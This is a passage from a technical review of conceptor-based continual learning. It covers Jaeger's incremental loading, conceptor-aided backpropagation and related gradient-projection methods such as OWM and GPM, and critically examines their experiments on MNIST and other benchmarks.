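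A pattern that repeats every seven steps produces seven different activation vectors, which normally span seven dimensions. The aperture in this experiment was 1,000, large enough to make the conceptors almost hard projections. Their singular values were either close to 1 or exactly 0, so each new pattern of period 7 raised the quota of A by about 0.07.

The fifth, sixth and seventh patterns were exact copies of the first three. The existing weights already reproduced them, so there was almost no error to fit, and the quota did not rise. The last pattern brought the quota to 0.99, and the network reproduced it poorly. If Jaeger had added more patterns, the network would have failed to store them too, but the stored ones would have been unharmed. This is because when F is close to zero, hardly any of the new activations reach the regression, and the penalty keeps D_inc close to zero.

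The mean recall error with incremental loading was 0.078, compared with 0.063 when Jaeger loaded all 16 patterns together. Joint loading gave similar errors for all the patterns, whereas incremental loading gave very small errors for many patterns and a large one for the last, because it protects earlier patterns even when this makes later ones less accurate.

His second experiment used 16 related patterns. Each was a mixture of two sine waves, one with a period of √30 steps (about 5.5) and the other with half that period, and the mixtures differed only in the weights and relative timing of the two waves. The first four patterns raised the quota to 0.52, but the other twelve together added only 0.26. The mean recall error was 0.136, against 0.131 for joint loading. (The quotas in the two experiments are not comparable, since the aperture was only 1.5 in the second.)

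After a few examples, the network could apparently produce mixtures of this kind in general. In repeated simulations, the increments to D shrank towards zero during loading, while the recall error stayed about the same for every pattern. But with unrelated patterns of period 6, the increments stayed large and the later patterns were less accurate. Jaeger also loaded 100 patterns of period 3 into one network of 100 neurons. If each pattern had needed three new directions, the network would have been full after 33. The first 20 or so behaved like unrelated patterns, but after that there was little left to learn, because all patterns of period 3 belong to a small family.

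These simulations also provide the most direct evidence that loading new patterns does not interfere with stored ones. For both the sine mixtures and the patterns of period 6, a pattern's recall error was about the same right after loading it as after loading all 16. In continual-learning terms, backward transfer was close to zero. But recall uses the right conceptor for each pattern, so the network always receives the equivalent of a task label.

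### Why incremental loading needs nearly hard conceptors

Incremental loading worked for patterns with almost hard conceptors and for patterns from one family, but Jaeger reports that it fails for patterns that meet neither condition. Such patterns have conceptors with many intermediate singular values, so F only partly blocks many directions, and loading a new pattern disturbs the old ones.

A single direction shows what goes wrong. Suppose F multiplies activations in this direction by f, the new pattern has energy r there, and fitting it requires a weight w. The regression sees only the shrunken activations, and its solution is

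d = wfr/(f²r + ρ).

If the penalty ρ is negligible, d is w/f. At f = 0.5, the regression doubles the weight to make up for the halved activations. But the network later applies this weight to activations that have not passed through F, so the new pattern receives twice the correction it needs, and any old pattern that uses the direction is disturbed more than it would have been without F. The procedure works as intended when f is close to 1, and also when f is so close to 0 that the penalty suppresses the weight.

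A larger penalty limits the damage at intermediate values of f. This probably helped with the sine mixtures, where ρ was 0.02 and the energy of the activations after applying F soon fell to around 0.0001. The penalty then dominated the regression, but this did little harm to recall because the network needed few new weights by that stage.

To handle other patterns, Jaeger hardens the conceptors before loading by pushing each singular value towards 0 or 1 with a steep S-shaped function. He tested this on a sequence that alternated between patterns of period 5 and sine mixtures. The original procedure would have failed on this sequence, but with hardened conceptors the mean recall error was 0.094. Loading the same patterns all at once gave an error of 0.19, even after a fair amount of tuning. Jaeger calls this advantage surprising and does not explain it, so it is weak evidence that incremental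 loading is better in general. The experiment does show that a soft projection is no advantage in this procedure, because Jaeger had to remove most of the softness to make it work on mixed patterns.

### Blending patterns and forming conceptors during recall

Conceptors can also produce patterns that were never stored. If C₁ and C₂ are the conceptors of two stored patterns, running the network with (1 − μ)C₁ + μC₂ gives a pattern between them, and moving μ gradually from 0 to 1 turns the first into the second. Values of μ outside that range extrapolate beyond the two patterns. According to de Jong's account of Jaeger's report, a network that stored two sine waves with periods of about 8.8 and 9.8 steps could produce waves with periods from about 7.5 to 11.9 steps. But when Jaeger blended three patterns from a two-parameter family, many results did not belong exactly to the family, and the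 errors grew with distance from the stored patterns.

Storing a conceptor for each pattern takes a lot of memory, because each one is as large as the matrix of recurrent weights. Jaeger raises the objection that "each new pattern adds another brain". In a network of 100 neurons, the conceptor of a signal that repeats every five steps has 10,000 entries, while the signal consists of five numbers. Storing only the directions with non-zero singular values reduces the 10,000 entries to about 500 numbers, which is still far more than the signal's five.

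One answer is to let the conceptor form during recall. The network first receives a short sample of the pattern as a cue, and a conceptor that starts at zero adapts to the activations. The cue then stops, and the conceptor enters the loop and continues to adapt. It follows the step-by-step learning rule from the previous section, applied to the activations after filtering, so C now affects the activations from which it learns. If a direction has energy q before filtering, it has energy s²q afterwards, so a settled value of s must satisfy

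s = s²q/(s²q + α⁻²).

One solution is s = 0. Any other solution must satisfy s(1 − s) = 1/(α²q), which is possible only if q is at least 4/α². Of the two solutions to this equation, only the one above ½ is stable. So s falls to zero in weak directions and usually ends up close to 1 in strong ones, which makes the conceptor nearly a hard projection, as incremental loading requires.

Jaeger tested this on a network of 100 neurons that had stored ten sine mixtures, with random noise as strong as the signal during recall. The mean recall error was 0.11, compared with 0.087 for stored conceptors. For ten patterns of period 5, the gap was much larger, at 0.070 against 0.0033, but it nearly vanished without noise. Noise helped with the sine mixtures, because without it some conceptors failed to form and others needed a million steps instead of 10,000. Each cue lasted only 10 or 12 steps, but before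 it the same pattern had driven the network for 20 or 100 steps to bring it into a suitable state.

The network could also continue sine mixtures it had never stored. As it stored more mixtures, its error on new ones fell and its error on stored ones rose, until the two were about equal. By then the network had learned the family of sine mixtures.

### One number per neuron

Conceptors that form during recall save storage, but their learning rule still updates a full matrix. It is also hard to see how a brain could carry out this rule, because the change at one connection depends on activity elsewhere in the network. In a 2014 report, Jaeger proposed random feature conceptors, which project the activations into a larger set of neurons, scale each of those neurons separately and project the result back. He found that recall was about as accurate as with full matrices when this set was two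 to five times the size of the network, but the aperture needed more careful tuning.

de Jong leaves out the larger set and scales the network's own neurons. Neuron i gets the factor

c_i = E[z_i²]/(E[z_i²] + α⁻²),

where z_i is its activation. This is the usual formula for s, applied to neurons instead of principal directions. For a network of 5,000 neurons, a full conceptor takes up 200 megabytes and a diagonal one 40 kilobytes. Filtering takes one multiplication per neuron, and the updating rule for each factor uses only the activity of its own neuron. De Jong concludes that diagonal conceptors are "not biologically implausible", a weaker claim than that brains use anything like them.

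However, a diagonal conceptor ignores how neurons vary together. Suppose one pattern always activates two neurons equally, and another activates them equally but with opposite signs. The activations lie along two perpendicular lines, so full conceptors separate the patterns easily, but their diagonal conceptors are identical. To address this, De Jong scales the neurons by a different random set of factors between 0 and 1 for each pattern when first driving the network, so that different patterns rely on different neurons. The activations from this run determine the pattern's diagonal conceptor. A second run, with that conceptor applied at each step, provides the data for fitting the recurrent weights.

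On the two sine waves and two five-step signals that Jaeger had used, diagonal conceptors were as accurate as full ones in a network of 100 neurons, but they were much more sensitive to the aperture. With the other settings fixed, full conceptors recalled the signals well at apertures from 10 to 10,000, but diagonal ones did so only from 6 to 9. Four chaotic signals were harder still. Raising the aperture of one from 10 to 11 made the recall of another unstable. This can happen because the diagonal conceptors are already in the loop when the recurrent weights are fitted, so changing one aperture changes the weights that all the patterns share. With full conceptors, one can adjust each aperture after loading without affecting the other patterns. In de Jong's tests, diagonal conceptors could blend stored patterns but not extrapolate beyond them.

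Jaeger left his own work on diagonal conceptors out of the 2017 paper because they were too sensitive to parameters. De Jong's training method makes them usable, but they remain sensitive to parameters. The method also fits the weights to all the patterns at once, and de Jong leaves the logical operations to future work, so these experiments do not show that diagonal conceptors can support incremental loading.

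### Correcting the network while it runs

A stored conceptor stays the same however the network behaves. Pourcel, Goldmann and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive control of recurrent neural networks using conceptors*, add a feedback loop that keeps adjusting it. At every step, the loop estimates a conceptor C from the network's current activations and moves it part of the way towards a target:

C_adapt = C − β(C − C_target).

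The network then uses C_adapt as its filter. The target is the conceptor of a stored pattern or a blend of several, and β sets the strength of the correction.

The first test of the loop used blends of two sine waves. With fixed conceptors, a network that had learned waves with periods of 20 and 35 steps stopped oscillating over about half of the blending range. This may be partly because averaging shrinks singular values. If one conceptor passes a direction in full and the other blocks it, their equal blend halves the activations in that direction at every step. With the loop, the same network produced steady waves at all the intermediate periods. This still worked when the longer period was 47.5 steps, but not when it was 50.

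In a second test, the researchers switched off 200 randomly chosen neurons in a 1,500-neuron network that reproduced a running movement. With a fixed conceptor, the movement froze in about half of ten trials. It continued when they used a version of the loop modified for this task, though slightly slower than before the damage.

The third test weakened the input without removing it, a change that training did not include. Pourcel and colleagues stacked four copies of a trained network, each with its own loop, and used random feature conceptors to reduce computation. The error fell from one copy to the next, and without the loops the stack did not correct the distortion. All three tests depend on a target conceptor from undisturbed training data. The loop can therefore return a network to activity it has learned, or to a blend of such activity, but it cannot find a new target if the task changes.

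## How does conceptor-aided backpropagation protect earlier tasks, and how well does it work?

Jaeger's incremental loading fits a single weight matrix by regression. In a deep network, changing one layer alters the inputs to the next, so a single regression cannot fit all the layers, and the network is trained by gradient descent. He and Jaeger (2017) adapted incremental loading to deep networks in *Overcoming Catastrophic Interference by Conceptors*. Their method, conceptor-aided backpropagation (CAB), trains the network as usual but multiplies each layer's weight gradient by that layer's free-space conceptor F. He and Jaeger (2018) presented CAB at ICLR in *Overcoming Catastrophic Interference Using Conceptor-Aided Backpropagation*.

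### From regression to gradient descent

For a new task with inputs x and targets y, the regression behind incremental loading finds the weight increment W_inc that minimises

E‖W_inc Fx − t‖² + ρ‖W_inc‖²,

where t = y − W_old x is the remaining error. Gradient descent can solve the same problem in small steps, using the gradient

2E[(W_inc Fx − t)(Fx)ᵀ] + 2ρW_inc.

Write W = W_old + W_inc for the current weights. Since F = I − A, the error W_inc Fx − t equals

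(Wx − y) − W_inc Ax.

He and Jaeger drop the last term. They argue that the penalty shrinks any part of W_inc that responds to the used space, so W_inc Ax fades to zero during training. The argument assumes that A is a hard projection, as He (2023), in *Continual lifelong learning in neural systems*, a doctoral thesis at Groningen, makes explicit. The gradient is then

2E[(Wx − y)(Fx)ᵀ] + 2ρ(W − W_old).

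Gradient descent with weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, uses the gradient 2E[(Wx − y)xᵀ] + 2ρW. CAB makes two changes. It replaces the factor xᵀ with (Fx)ᵀ, where Fx is the filtered input, and it penalises the change in the weights since the last task instead of the weights themselves. The error Wx − y still uses the unfiltered input, so the weights stop growing once the output is right. CAB therefore avoids the overshoot that spoiled incremental loading with soft conceptors.

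(Both papers and the thesis print the single-layer update rule with a plus sign before the penalty term, which would push the weights away from their old values. Gradient descent needs a minus sign there, and the gradient they give for deep networks is correct.)

In the two-input example from the first section, the layer must output 1 for the old input (1, 0) and 0 for the new input (0.6, 0.8). With α = 4, the old input has s = 16/17 along the first axis, so F multiplies gradients along that axis by 1/17 and leaves those along the second axis unchanged. If we ignore the small penalty, training ends at the weights (0.968, −0.726), which solve the new task and lower the old output from 1 to 0.968. The old output fell to 0.64 with plain gradient descent and stayed at 1 with a hard projection.

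### The algorithm, layer by layer

In a deep network, let b be the vector of activations that enters a layer, with a constant 1 added at the end so that the biases count as ordinary weights. The layer computes Wb and applies a non-linear function. With g for the error signal at Wb (δ in the first section), ordinary backpropagation gives the weights the gradient gbᵀ. For each task, CAB goes through these steps:

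1. At every layer, set F = I − A. Before the first task A is zero, so F is the identity.
2. Run a batch of the task's examples through the network and compute the loss.
3. Work backwards from the output. At each layer, change the weights using the gradient gbᵀF + 2λ(W − W_old), where W_old holds the weights from the end of the previous task and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Send the error signal down to the layer below in the usual way, without F.
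4. Repeat the last two steps until training converges, leaving F unchanged.
5. Run a batch of the task's examples through the trained network, record the activations at each layer, and compute their conceptor C.
6. Replace A with A OR C at every layer.

Step 5 needs fresh activations because training has changed the hidden layers' outputs, and only the final activations matter for the finished task. These activations must include the constant 1. He and Jaeger omit it when they describe this step, but without it A has one row and one column too few.

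Every gradient step adds a matrix whose rightmost factor is F, and the penalty only rescales the change made so far. The total change since the last task therefore has the form MF for some matrix M, and it shifts a layer's response to an old input x by MFx. In a direction where the earlier tasks have a total energy of σ, F scales the input by 1/(1 + α²σ), so strongly used directions barely contribute to the shift. But this factor is never zero, so F slows changes in the used directions but does not prevent them. The penalty helps because F does not multiply it, so it still limits the change at full strength where F has weakened the gradient.

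CAB stores no inputs from earlier tasks. It keeps one matrix A per layer of weights, and their size does not grow with the number of tasks. In a network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs, the two matrices have about 626,000 entries in total, almost eight times the number of weights. That is enough space to store about 800 MNIST images. CAB also requires a signal when one task ends and the next begins, but it does not require task labels at test time.

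The time to compute a conceptor grows as nN² + N³, where n is the number of examples and N the number of units. For the 55,000 training images of MNIST, with 784 pixels each, He and Jaeger measured an average of 0.42 seconds on an ordinary notebook computer. Each layer needs this computation only once per task, but filtering happens at every training step. At the input layer of the network above, filtering takes about 616,000 multiplications per image, compared with 78,500 to form the gradient. One could instead filter all the images once at the start of a task, but the hidden layers' activations change during training and have to be filtered at every step. He and Jaeger mention that a conceptor could also adapt step by step, with on the order of N² operations per update, but they did not try it.

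### Ten shuffled versions of MNIST

The first test in the conference paper was permuted MNIST, a common benchmark. Each task applies one random shuffle of the pixels to every image, and the network must still recognise the digits. All tasks are equally hard for a network that doesn't use the spatial arrangement of the pixels. He and Jaeger trained a network of 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs on ten tasks in sequence, with an aperture of 4. The tasks shared the ten outputs, so this was a domain-incremental test. After the last task, the average accuracy over all ten was 95.2 per cent.

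They also ran elastic weight consolidation on the same network, using another researcher's code, and it did worse than CAB. They tuned it a fair amount but warn that it may still not have been at its best. As a check, they cite Kemker and colleagues, who reached about 93 per cent with elastic weight consolidation on ten permuted tasks, using a larger network with two hidden layers of 400 units each. That result makes poor tuning less likely to explain the whole difference, but it came from a different network and different code. In the conference paper's abstract, they claim that CAB beat two other methods on both tests, but the permuted test compared it only with elastic weight consolidation.

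The 95.2 per cent is also hard to interpret on its own, because He and Jaeger report neither backward transfer nor the accuracy of the same network trained on all ten tasks together. The missing 4.8 points could come from forgetting, from later tasks training less well, or from the network having only 100 hidden units.

Later tasks took up less new space. At the input layer, the second task raised the quota of A by 0.1, equivalent to about 78 full directions, and the tenth raised it by only 0.03, or about 24. Each task on its own occupies the same share of the input space, since shuffling pixels only reorders them. According to He and Jaeger, the later increases were smaller because a new task was more likely to overlap with space already in use.

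Suppose every task has odds of 1 in some direction, meaning s = 0.5. When OR combines the tasks, the second raises the combined s from 0.50 to 0.67, but the tenth raises it only from 0.90 to 0.91. Both add the same energy, but much less free space is left by the tenth.

For Jaeger's sine mixtures, a small increase in quota meant that the network had little left to learn. With shuffled images, a small increase is a sign that the network has little room left to learn, because weights that recognise digits under one shuffle are of little use under another. The quota only measures where the inputs lie, so it cannot distinguish between these two cases.

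### Five digits, then the other five

For the disjoint MNIST test, He and Jaeger split the data into the digits 0 to 4 and the digits 5 to 9. The network learned the two groups one after the other, then had to classify images from both as one of the ten digits. This is a class-incremental test, the setting in which elastic weight consolidation failed completely in van de Ven and Tolias's experiments. CAB, with 800 hidden units and an aperture of 9, reached 94.91 ± 0.30 per cent accuracy over ten runs.

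He and Jaeger compared this result with figures that Lee and colleagues had published earlier in 2017. Lee and colleagues' own method, incremental moment matching, had scored highest, at 94.12 ± 0.27 per cent. It treats the weights learned for each task as a Gaussian distribution and merges the distributions into a single set of weights. Elastic weight consolidation had scored 52.72 ± 1.36 per cent, little more than a network would score by recognising only the second group of digits.

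The gap of 0.79 points between CAB and incremental moment matching is larger than the variation between runs, but the two methods were tested on different networks. Lee and colleagues used two hidden layers of 800 rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones unchanged. He and Jaeger used one hidden layer of sigmoid units, which map every input to a value between 0 and 1. They count the smaller network in CAB's favour, which is reasonable if a larger network makes the test easier. But nobody had run both methods on the same network, and the unit type could matter as much as the size. It is safest to conclude that CAB was about as good as the best published method of the time on this test, and far better than elastic weight consolidation.

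Training on two groups of five digits is also the easiest class-incremental version of MNIST, because only one later task can cause forgetting. Van de Ven and Tolias's version uses five pairs of digits, so four later tasks can make the network forget the first pair.

### Why the disjoint test is harder

The 2017 report includes an analysis, missing from the conference paper, of why disjoint MNIST should be harder for CAB than permuted MNIST. CAB can correct errors on a new task only through the parts of the task's inputs that earlier tasks do not use, so overlap between inputs makes learning harder. He and Jaeger computed conceptors from the raw images and compared them using Jaeger's similarity measure. The similarity was about 0.3 on average between the original and shuffled images, and about 0.95 between the digits 0 to 4 and the digits 5 to 9, since images of different digits have similar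 strokes in similar places.

They also filtered images of the digits 0 to 4 through the negation of each conceptor, to show how much of each image CAB could still use to learn a new task. The filtered digits were still fairly easy to tell apart after the network had trained on shuffled images, but much less legible after it had trained on the digits 5 to 9.

He and Jaeger do not give the aperture of these conceptors, although the similarity depends on it. The measure also covers only the input layer, and a similarity of 0.95 does not mean that 5 per cent of the space is free. The accuracies in the two papers are close, but they do not show which test is harder, because the 95.2 per cent comes from ten tasks on a small hidden layer and the 94.91 per cent from two tasks on a large one. The thesis allows a closer comparison. He ran CAB there on just two permuted tasks and got an average of 97.34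 per cent, 2.4 points above the disjoint result. However, the network was again different, and the permuted test does not require telling the digits of one task from those of another.

By analogy with Jaeger's recurrent networks, the conference paper describes permuted MNIST as a set of unrelated tasks and disjoint MNIST as a set of tasks from one family. With CAB, however, belonging to one family makes new tasks harder to learn instead of easier, because the inputs are alike but the required answers differ. The 2017 report leaves open how similarity between tasks could become an advantage.

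### When every task has the same inputs

The extreme case is a series of tasks with identical inputs, such as answering different questions about the same photographs. The thesis shows why CAB cannot learn these tasks if its conceptors are nearly hard. At the first layer, the new inputs lie entirely in the used space, so Fb and the gradient g(Fb)ᵀ are close to zero. The first layer therefore stays essentially the same and sends the same activations to the second layer. The same argument applies at each later layer, so the network's output stays essentially the same too.

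To test this, He turned MNIST into ten yes-or-no tasks. The first was to decide whether an image showed a 0, the second whether it showed a 1, and so on. Every task used all the training images and had its own output unit. The network had two hidden layers of 800 units. After the tenth task, it had to identify which of the ten digits each image showed.

| Training method | Accuracy on ten digits |
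|---|---|
| All ten tasks together | 98.18% (best of five runs) |
| CAB, α = 6 | 23.74% |
| CAB, α = 0.15 | 69.73% (best of five runs) |
| CAB, α = 10⁻⁷ | 49.16% |
| Hidden layers frozen after the first task | 64.59% |

With an aperture of 6, the network stopped learning after about three tasks. With an aperture of 10⁻⁷, F is practically the identity, so CAB becomes ordinary backpropagation, and the network learned every task but forgot the earlier ones. The best aperture He found was 0.15, at which a direction needs an energy of about 44 before F halves its gradient. With this aperture, the network partly learned new tasks, partly forgot earlier ones, and scored 28 points below joint training.

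This test may understate how well CAB can work. Each task has its own output weights, so they need no protection, but CAB as published filters their gradients too. The thesis does not say whether He made an exception for them. The accuracy of 23.74 per cent, far below the 64.59 per cent from training the output weights alone, suggests that he did not. Exempting them would probably raise CAB's accuracy to at least that of the frozen network, though the hidden layers would still be unable to learn new features.

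The aperture is also hard to choose in advance. The best values were 4, 9 and 0.15 in three experiments, all on MNIST images. He and Jaeger recommend choosing the aperture by cross-validation, which means comparing settings on data held back from training. But measuring how a setting balances old tasks against new ones requires running the whole sequence and keeping test examples from the old tasks. A system that receives its tasks one at a time cannot do this before it starts.

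### Protecting a layer's outputs instead of its inputs

Since the data fix the inputs and their overlap, He proposed protecting the other side of each layer. Conceptor-based pseudo-rehearsal allows any change to the weights as long as the layer's outputs change only in directions that the earlier tasks do not use. For a layer with old weights W_old, new weights W_new and non-linear function f, it adds the penalty

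γE‖C[f(W_new ε) − f(W_old ε)]‖²

to the loss, where γ sets its strength. C is the combined conceptor of the outputs that all earlier tasks produced at this layer, and ε is a vector of random numbers from a standard normal distribution. The same noise goes through the old and the new weights, and the penalty grows with any difference in the used directions. "Rehearsal" is the usual name for mixing old examples into new training, and here noise takes the place of the old examples. He chose general noise instead of imitating the old activations because the rule has to hold for any input the layer might receive, including activations that change as the layers below it learn.

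This rule allows a layer's response to an old input to change, so the old answers stay intact only if the next layer's output doesn't depend on the directions in which the change appears. He proves that this holds for ridge regression. If W_lin is the solution without a penalty, the solution with one is W_lin C, where C is the conceptor of the regression's inputs and α⁻² equals the strength of the penalty. The penalised weights therefore don't respond to the directions that the conceptor blocks.

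He found no such proof for the hidden layers of a deep network and tested them experimentally instead. The weights between two hidden layers of 800 units hardly responded to directions in which the activations varied little, but only when the network was trained with weight decay. The protection therefore depends on how the network learned its earlier tasks, and a network that someone else trained without weight decay might not have it.

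On the ten yes-or-no tasks, pseudo-rehearsal averaged 98.03 per cent over five runs, almost the same as joint training's best result. On two permuted tasks, the case that suits CAB, it scored 97.3 per cent to CAB's 97.34. All these tests used an aperture of 4 and the same other settings, which is better evidence of robustness than there is for CAB. If a hidden layer fills up, one can add units to it, which is usually impossible for the input layer that limits CAB.

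In the yes-or-no tasks, however, the network saw images of all ten digits during every task, and only the labels changed. The high score therefore does not come from a standard class-incremental test, where images of the old classes disappear when their task ends. He also reports 99.05 per cent on the digits 0 to 4 followed by 5 to 9, against 99.0 per cent for an earlier method by Serra and colleagues. The 99.05 per cent is not comparable with CAB's 94.91 per cent because it is an average over two tasks with separate output weights, and the thesis does not state that the network had to choose among all ten digits.

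### Convolutional networks

Two later student projects at Groningen tried pseudo-rehearsal on harder image tasks. *Exploring Conceptor Regularization for Incremental Learning of Segmentation Tasks* (van de Langemheen, 2022) describes both. In the earlier project, Paul Hofman adapted the method to convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position of an image. A small convolutional network did slightly better than He's network on the ten yes-or-no MNIST tasks.

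Hofman then used Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, where the network had to mark all the pixels belonging to roads, then cars, then buildings. The score was the area shared by the marked and true regions divided by the total area they covered, so a perfect match scored 1. The network scored 0.78 after two tasks and 0.57 after three, while joint training scored 0.84 both times.

The layers did not seem full, since their quotas were still well below 0.5. Hofman suggested that no small change to the weights could reduce both the error on the new task and the conceptor penalty, so learning would first have to increase the penalty. Van de Langemheen adds that the quota may be misleading in convolutional networks. A conceptor for a whole layer can show a free direction that combines several filters. But the weights in one filter affect only that filter's output, so training cannot use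 such a direction as the conceptor implies.

van de Langemheen therefore tried a separate conceptor for each filter, and a second level of conceptors that track which combinations of filters are in use. This also saved computation, because inverting the matrix for a layer of more than about 10,000 units takes too long. But pseudo-rehearsal still could not learn the segmentation tasks one at a time. The penalty was too large at the start of a new task and became numerically unstable, and van de Langemheen concludes that the loss and the training procedure themselves need to change.

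### A rival projection, and longer sequences

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2018) provide the main outside comparison in *Continuous Learning of Context-dependent Processing in Neural Networks*. They propose orthogonal weights modification (OWM), which, like CAB, multiplies each gradient by a matrix computed from old inputs. They report that OWM protects earlier tasks much better than CAB and credit this to its orthogonal projector.

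The two matrices are more alike than that explanation suggests. If the columns of X are the n old inputs and κ is a small constant, the OWM matrix is

P = I − X(XᵀX + κI)⁻¹Xᵀ = κ(XXᵀ + κI)⁻¹.

The free-space conceptor of the same inputs, with R = XXᵀ/n, is

F = I − C = (n/α²)(XXᵀ + (n/α²)I)⁻¹.

The two are equal when α² = n/κ, so P is a free-space conceptor with a large aperture rather than an exact projector. For 55,000 inputs and κ = 1, the aperture would be about 235, compared with the 4 and 9 that He and Jaeger used. In CAB, too, a larger aperture protects old tasks more strongly but makes new ones harder to learn. The formulas therefore imply that OWM should protect old tasks better, though this may be due more to the choice of aperture than to a difference in principle. CAB also penalizes weight changes, which OWM's rule does not.

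The longest sequence in the CAB papers is the ten permuted tasks, and their only class-incremental test has two steps. *Conceptors for ruling nonlinear (neural) dynamics*, a web page of Jaeger's research group MINDS, nevertheless describes the work as training deep networks on "long task sequences". There appears to be no published test of CAB on a longer class-incremental sequence, not even the standard five pairs of MNIST digits.

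The nearest evidence comes from OWM. Zeng and colleagues used it to train a classifier, one category at a time, on features that an already trained network extracted from photographs. After 1,000 ImageNet categories, the classifier reached 75.24 per cent accuracy, compared with 78.31 per cent for training on all categories together and 4.27 per cent for sequential training without protection. With 3,755 handwritten Chinese characters, the figures were 93.46, 97.46 and 35.86 per cent. Since P has the same form as F, CAB with a suitable aperture might do about as well in the same conditions. But those conditions were easier than in the CAB experiments, because the features stayed fixed and OWM had to protect only the classifier. The network in the CAB experiments had to keep learning features from raw pixels while protecting every layer.

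## How does soft projection differ from hard null-space projection?

CAB and OWM multiply gradients by matrices of the same form, and that form shows how a soft projection turns into a hard one. Subtracting C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹ from the identity gives

I − C = (I + α²R)⁻¹,

so a direction in which the old inputs have energy σ keeps the fraction

f = 1/(1 + α²σ)

of its gradient. After several tasks, σ is the sum of the energies from all of them, because OR adds correlation matrices.

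As α grows, f falls towards 0 where σ is positive and stays at 1 where σ is zero, so the soft projection approaches the hard projection onto the null space of R.

The old inputs (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) show the difference between a soft projection and a hard cut-off. They have energy 1 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second, and the weights (1, 0) give the required output of 1 for both. The layer must now learn to output 0 for the new input (0.6, 0.8), using gradient steps of size 1. The last two columns give the root-mean-square change in the old outputs after training and the number of steps needed to bring the new error below 1 per cent of its initial value.

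| Rule | Fraction kept, energy 1 | Fraction kept, energy 0.01 | Change in old outputs | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No projection | 1 | 1 | 0.363 | 1 |
| Soft, α = 1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.229 | 3 |
| Soft, α = 4 | 0.059 | 0.86 | 0.081 | 6 |
| Soft, α = 10 | 0.0099 | 0.50 | 0.075 | 12 |
| Soft, α = 100 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.075 | about 720 |
| Hard cut-off between the two energies | 0 | 1 | 0.075 | 5 |
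| Strict null space | 0 | 0 | 0 | never learns |

At α = 4, the soft projection is almost as good as the hard cut-off on both counts. Raising α from 10 to 100 makes training about 60 times slower but barely changes the final weights, which depend only on the ratio between the two fractions. When α²σ is large in both directions, each fraction f is close to 1/(α²σ), so increasing α further shrinks both by nearly the same factor. A very large aperture therefore resembles strict null-space projection only when training is short.

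We can also bound how much a single step changes the old outputs. With step size η, a gradient of size 1 along a direction with energy σ moves the weights by ηf and changes the old outputs by η²σf² in mean square. This change is largest at σ = α⁻², where f = 1/2, and there it equals η²/(4α²). It is small for strongly used directions because f is tiny, and for weakly used ones because the old inputs have little energy there. So for a gradient matrix G, one step changes the old outputs by at most η‖G‖/(2α) in root mean square, whatever the old inputs are. A hard cut-off at energy σ_c has the bound η‖G‖√σ_c instead, and the change is largest for a direction just below the cut-off.

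### The published projectors on one scale

The previous section showed that the OWM matrix is a free-space conceptor with α² = n/κ, where n is the number of old inputs and κ the small constant in its formula. In practice OWM is softer than that, because Zeng and colleagues update the matrix with the mean input of each batch instead of every input. Averaging a batch of B independent examples preserves their mean but divides their variance by B. If the two old inputs in the example formed one batch, their mean would be (1, 0), and OWM would leave the second axis completely open. With 55,000 examples in batches of 100 and κ = 1, the effective aperture would be about 23 for the mean input and 2.3 for variation around it, compared with 235 if every input counted separately. OWM's apertures may therefore not have been larger than the 4 and 9 that He and Jaeger used for CAB.

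Zeng and colleagues measure a layer's capacity by the number of directions that old inputs have not yet used. If the whole network runs out of these directions, they suggest increasing κ as one remedy. This is equivalent to using a smaller conceptor aperture, which makes OWM's projection softer and leaves more room for new tasks.

Gradient projection memory (GPM) makes a hard cut. After each task, Saha and colleagues run a sample of its examples through the network and find the singular vectors of each layer's activations. They keep the smallest number of leading vectors that together hold a chosen share of the energy, and store them as the columns of a matrix M. Later gradients G become

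G − GMMᵀ,

so stored directions keep nothing and all others keep everything. For later tasks, they first remove the part of the activations that already lies in stored directions, then add the strongest directions of the remainder. Kao, Jensen and colleagues (2021), in *Natural continual learning*, describe GPM as "a discretized version of OWM".

In the two-direction example, the first axis holds 99.01 per cent of the energy. GPM blocks only that axis if the required share is 99 per cent, but at 99.5 per cent it blocks both axes and the layer stops learning.

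Adam-NSCL, the method of Wang and colleagues from the first section, also makes a hard cut, but it sets the threshold as a multiple of the layer's smallest singular value. The projection is UUᵀ, where the columns of U are the free directions. The weakest direction always counts as free, so the layer can still learn something even when every direction matters to old tasks.

*LibContinual* (2025), a paper on a continual-learning software library, says this projection strictly avoids interference, which would be true only if the free directions had no energy at all. *Balancing Stability and Plasticity through Advanced Null Space in Continual Learning* (2022) reports results that show how much forgetting occurs with the approximation. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, split into ten tasks, Adam-NSCL had a backward transfer of −2.98 points, compared with −2.83 for elastic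 weight consolidation. Its average accuracy was about four points higher, so its advantage there came from learning the tasks better to begin with.

Scaled gradient projection (SGP) lies between the two kinds. According to *CODE-CL*, it keeps GPM's stored directions but scales each by its importance instead of blocking them all fully. This replaces MMᵀ with MΛMᵀ, where Λ is a diagonal matrix of weights. Directions not stored in M are unrestricted. *CODE-CL* uses I − C, the same soft projection as CAB.

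| Method | Fraction of the gradient kept | What sets the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| GPM | 0 or 1 | Share of the layer's total energy |
| Adam-NSCL | 0 or 1 | Multiple of the layer's smallest singular value |
| SGP | Graded in stored directions, 1 in the others | Energy share for storage, importance for the grading |
| OWM | κ/(nσ + κ) | Constant κ |
| CAB and *CODE-CL* | 1/(1 + α²σ) | Aperture α |

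GPM and Adam-NSCL set their boundaries relative to the layer's other energies. If we multiply every activation by 10, they choose the same directions, whereas a conceptor with a fixed aperture moves much closer to a hard projection. A relative boundary is easier to reuse across layers and networks. But it can also block a direction in one layer and leave a direction with the same energy free in another, even though the same weight change would damage both layers' outputs equally.

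NuSA-CL, a hard method from *Memory-Free Continual Learning with Null Space Adaptation for Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models* (2025), looks for free directions in a layer's weights instead of its activations. It confines the new task's weight change to the directions in which the current weights are weakest. This needs no record of old inputs, but the argument that old outputs are protected no longer applies. Suppose the weights are (1, 0) and the old inputs are (1, 3) and (1, −3). The second weight is zero, but the inputs vary strongly along that axis, so changing that weight by 0.1 would shift the old outputs by 0.3.

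### What long training does to a soft projection

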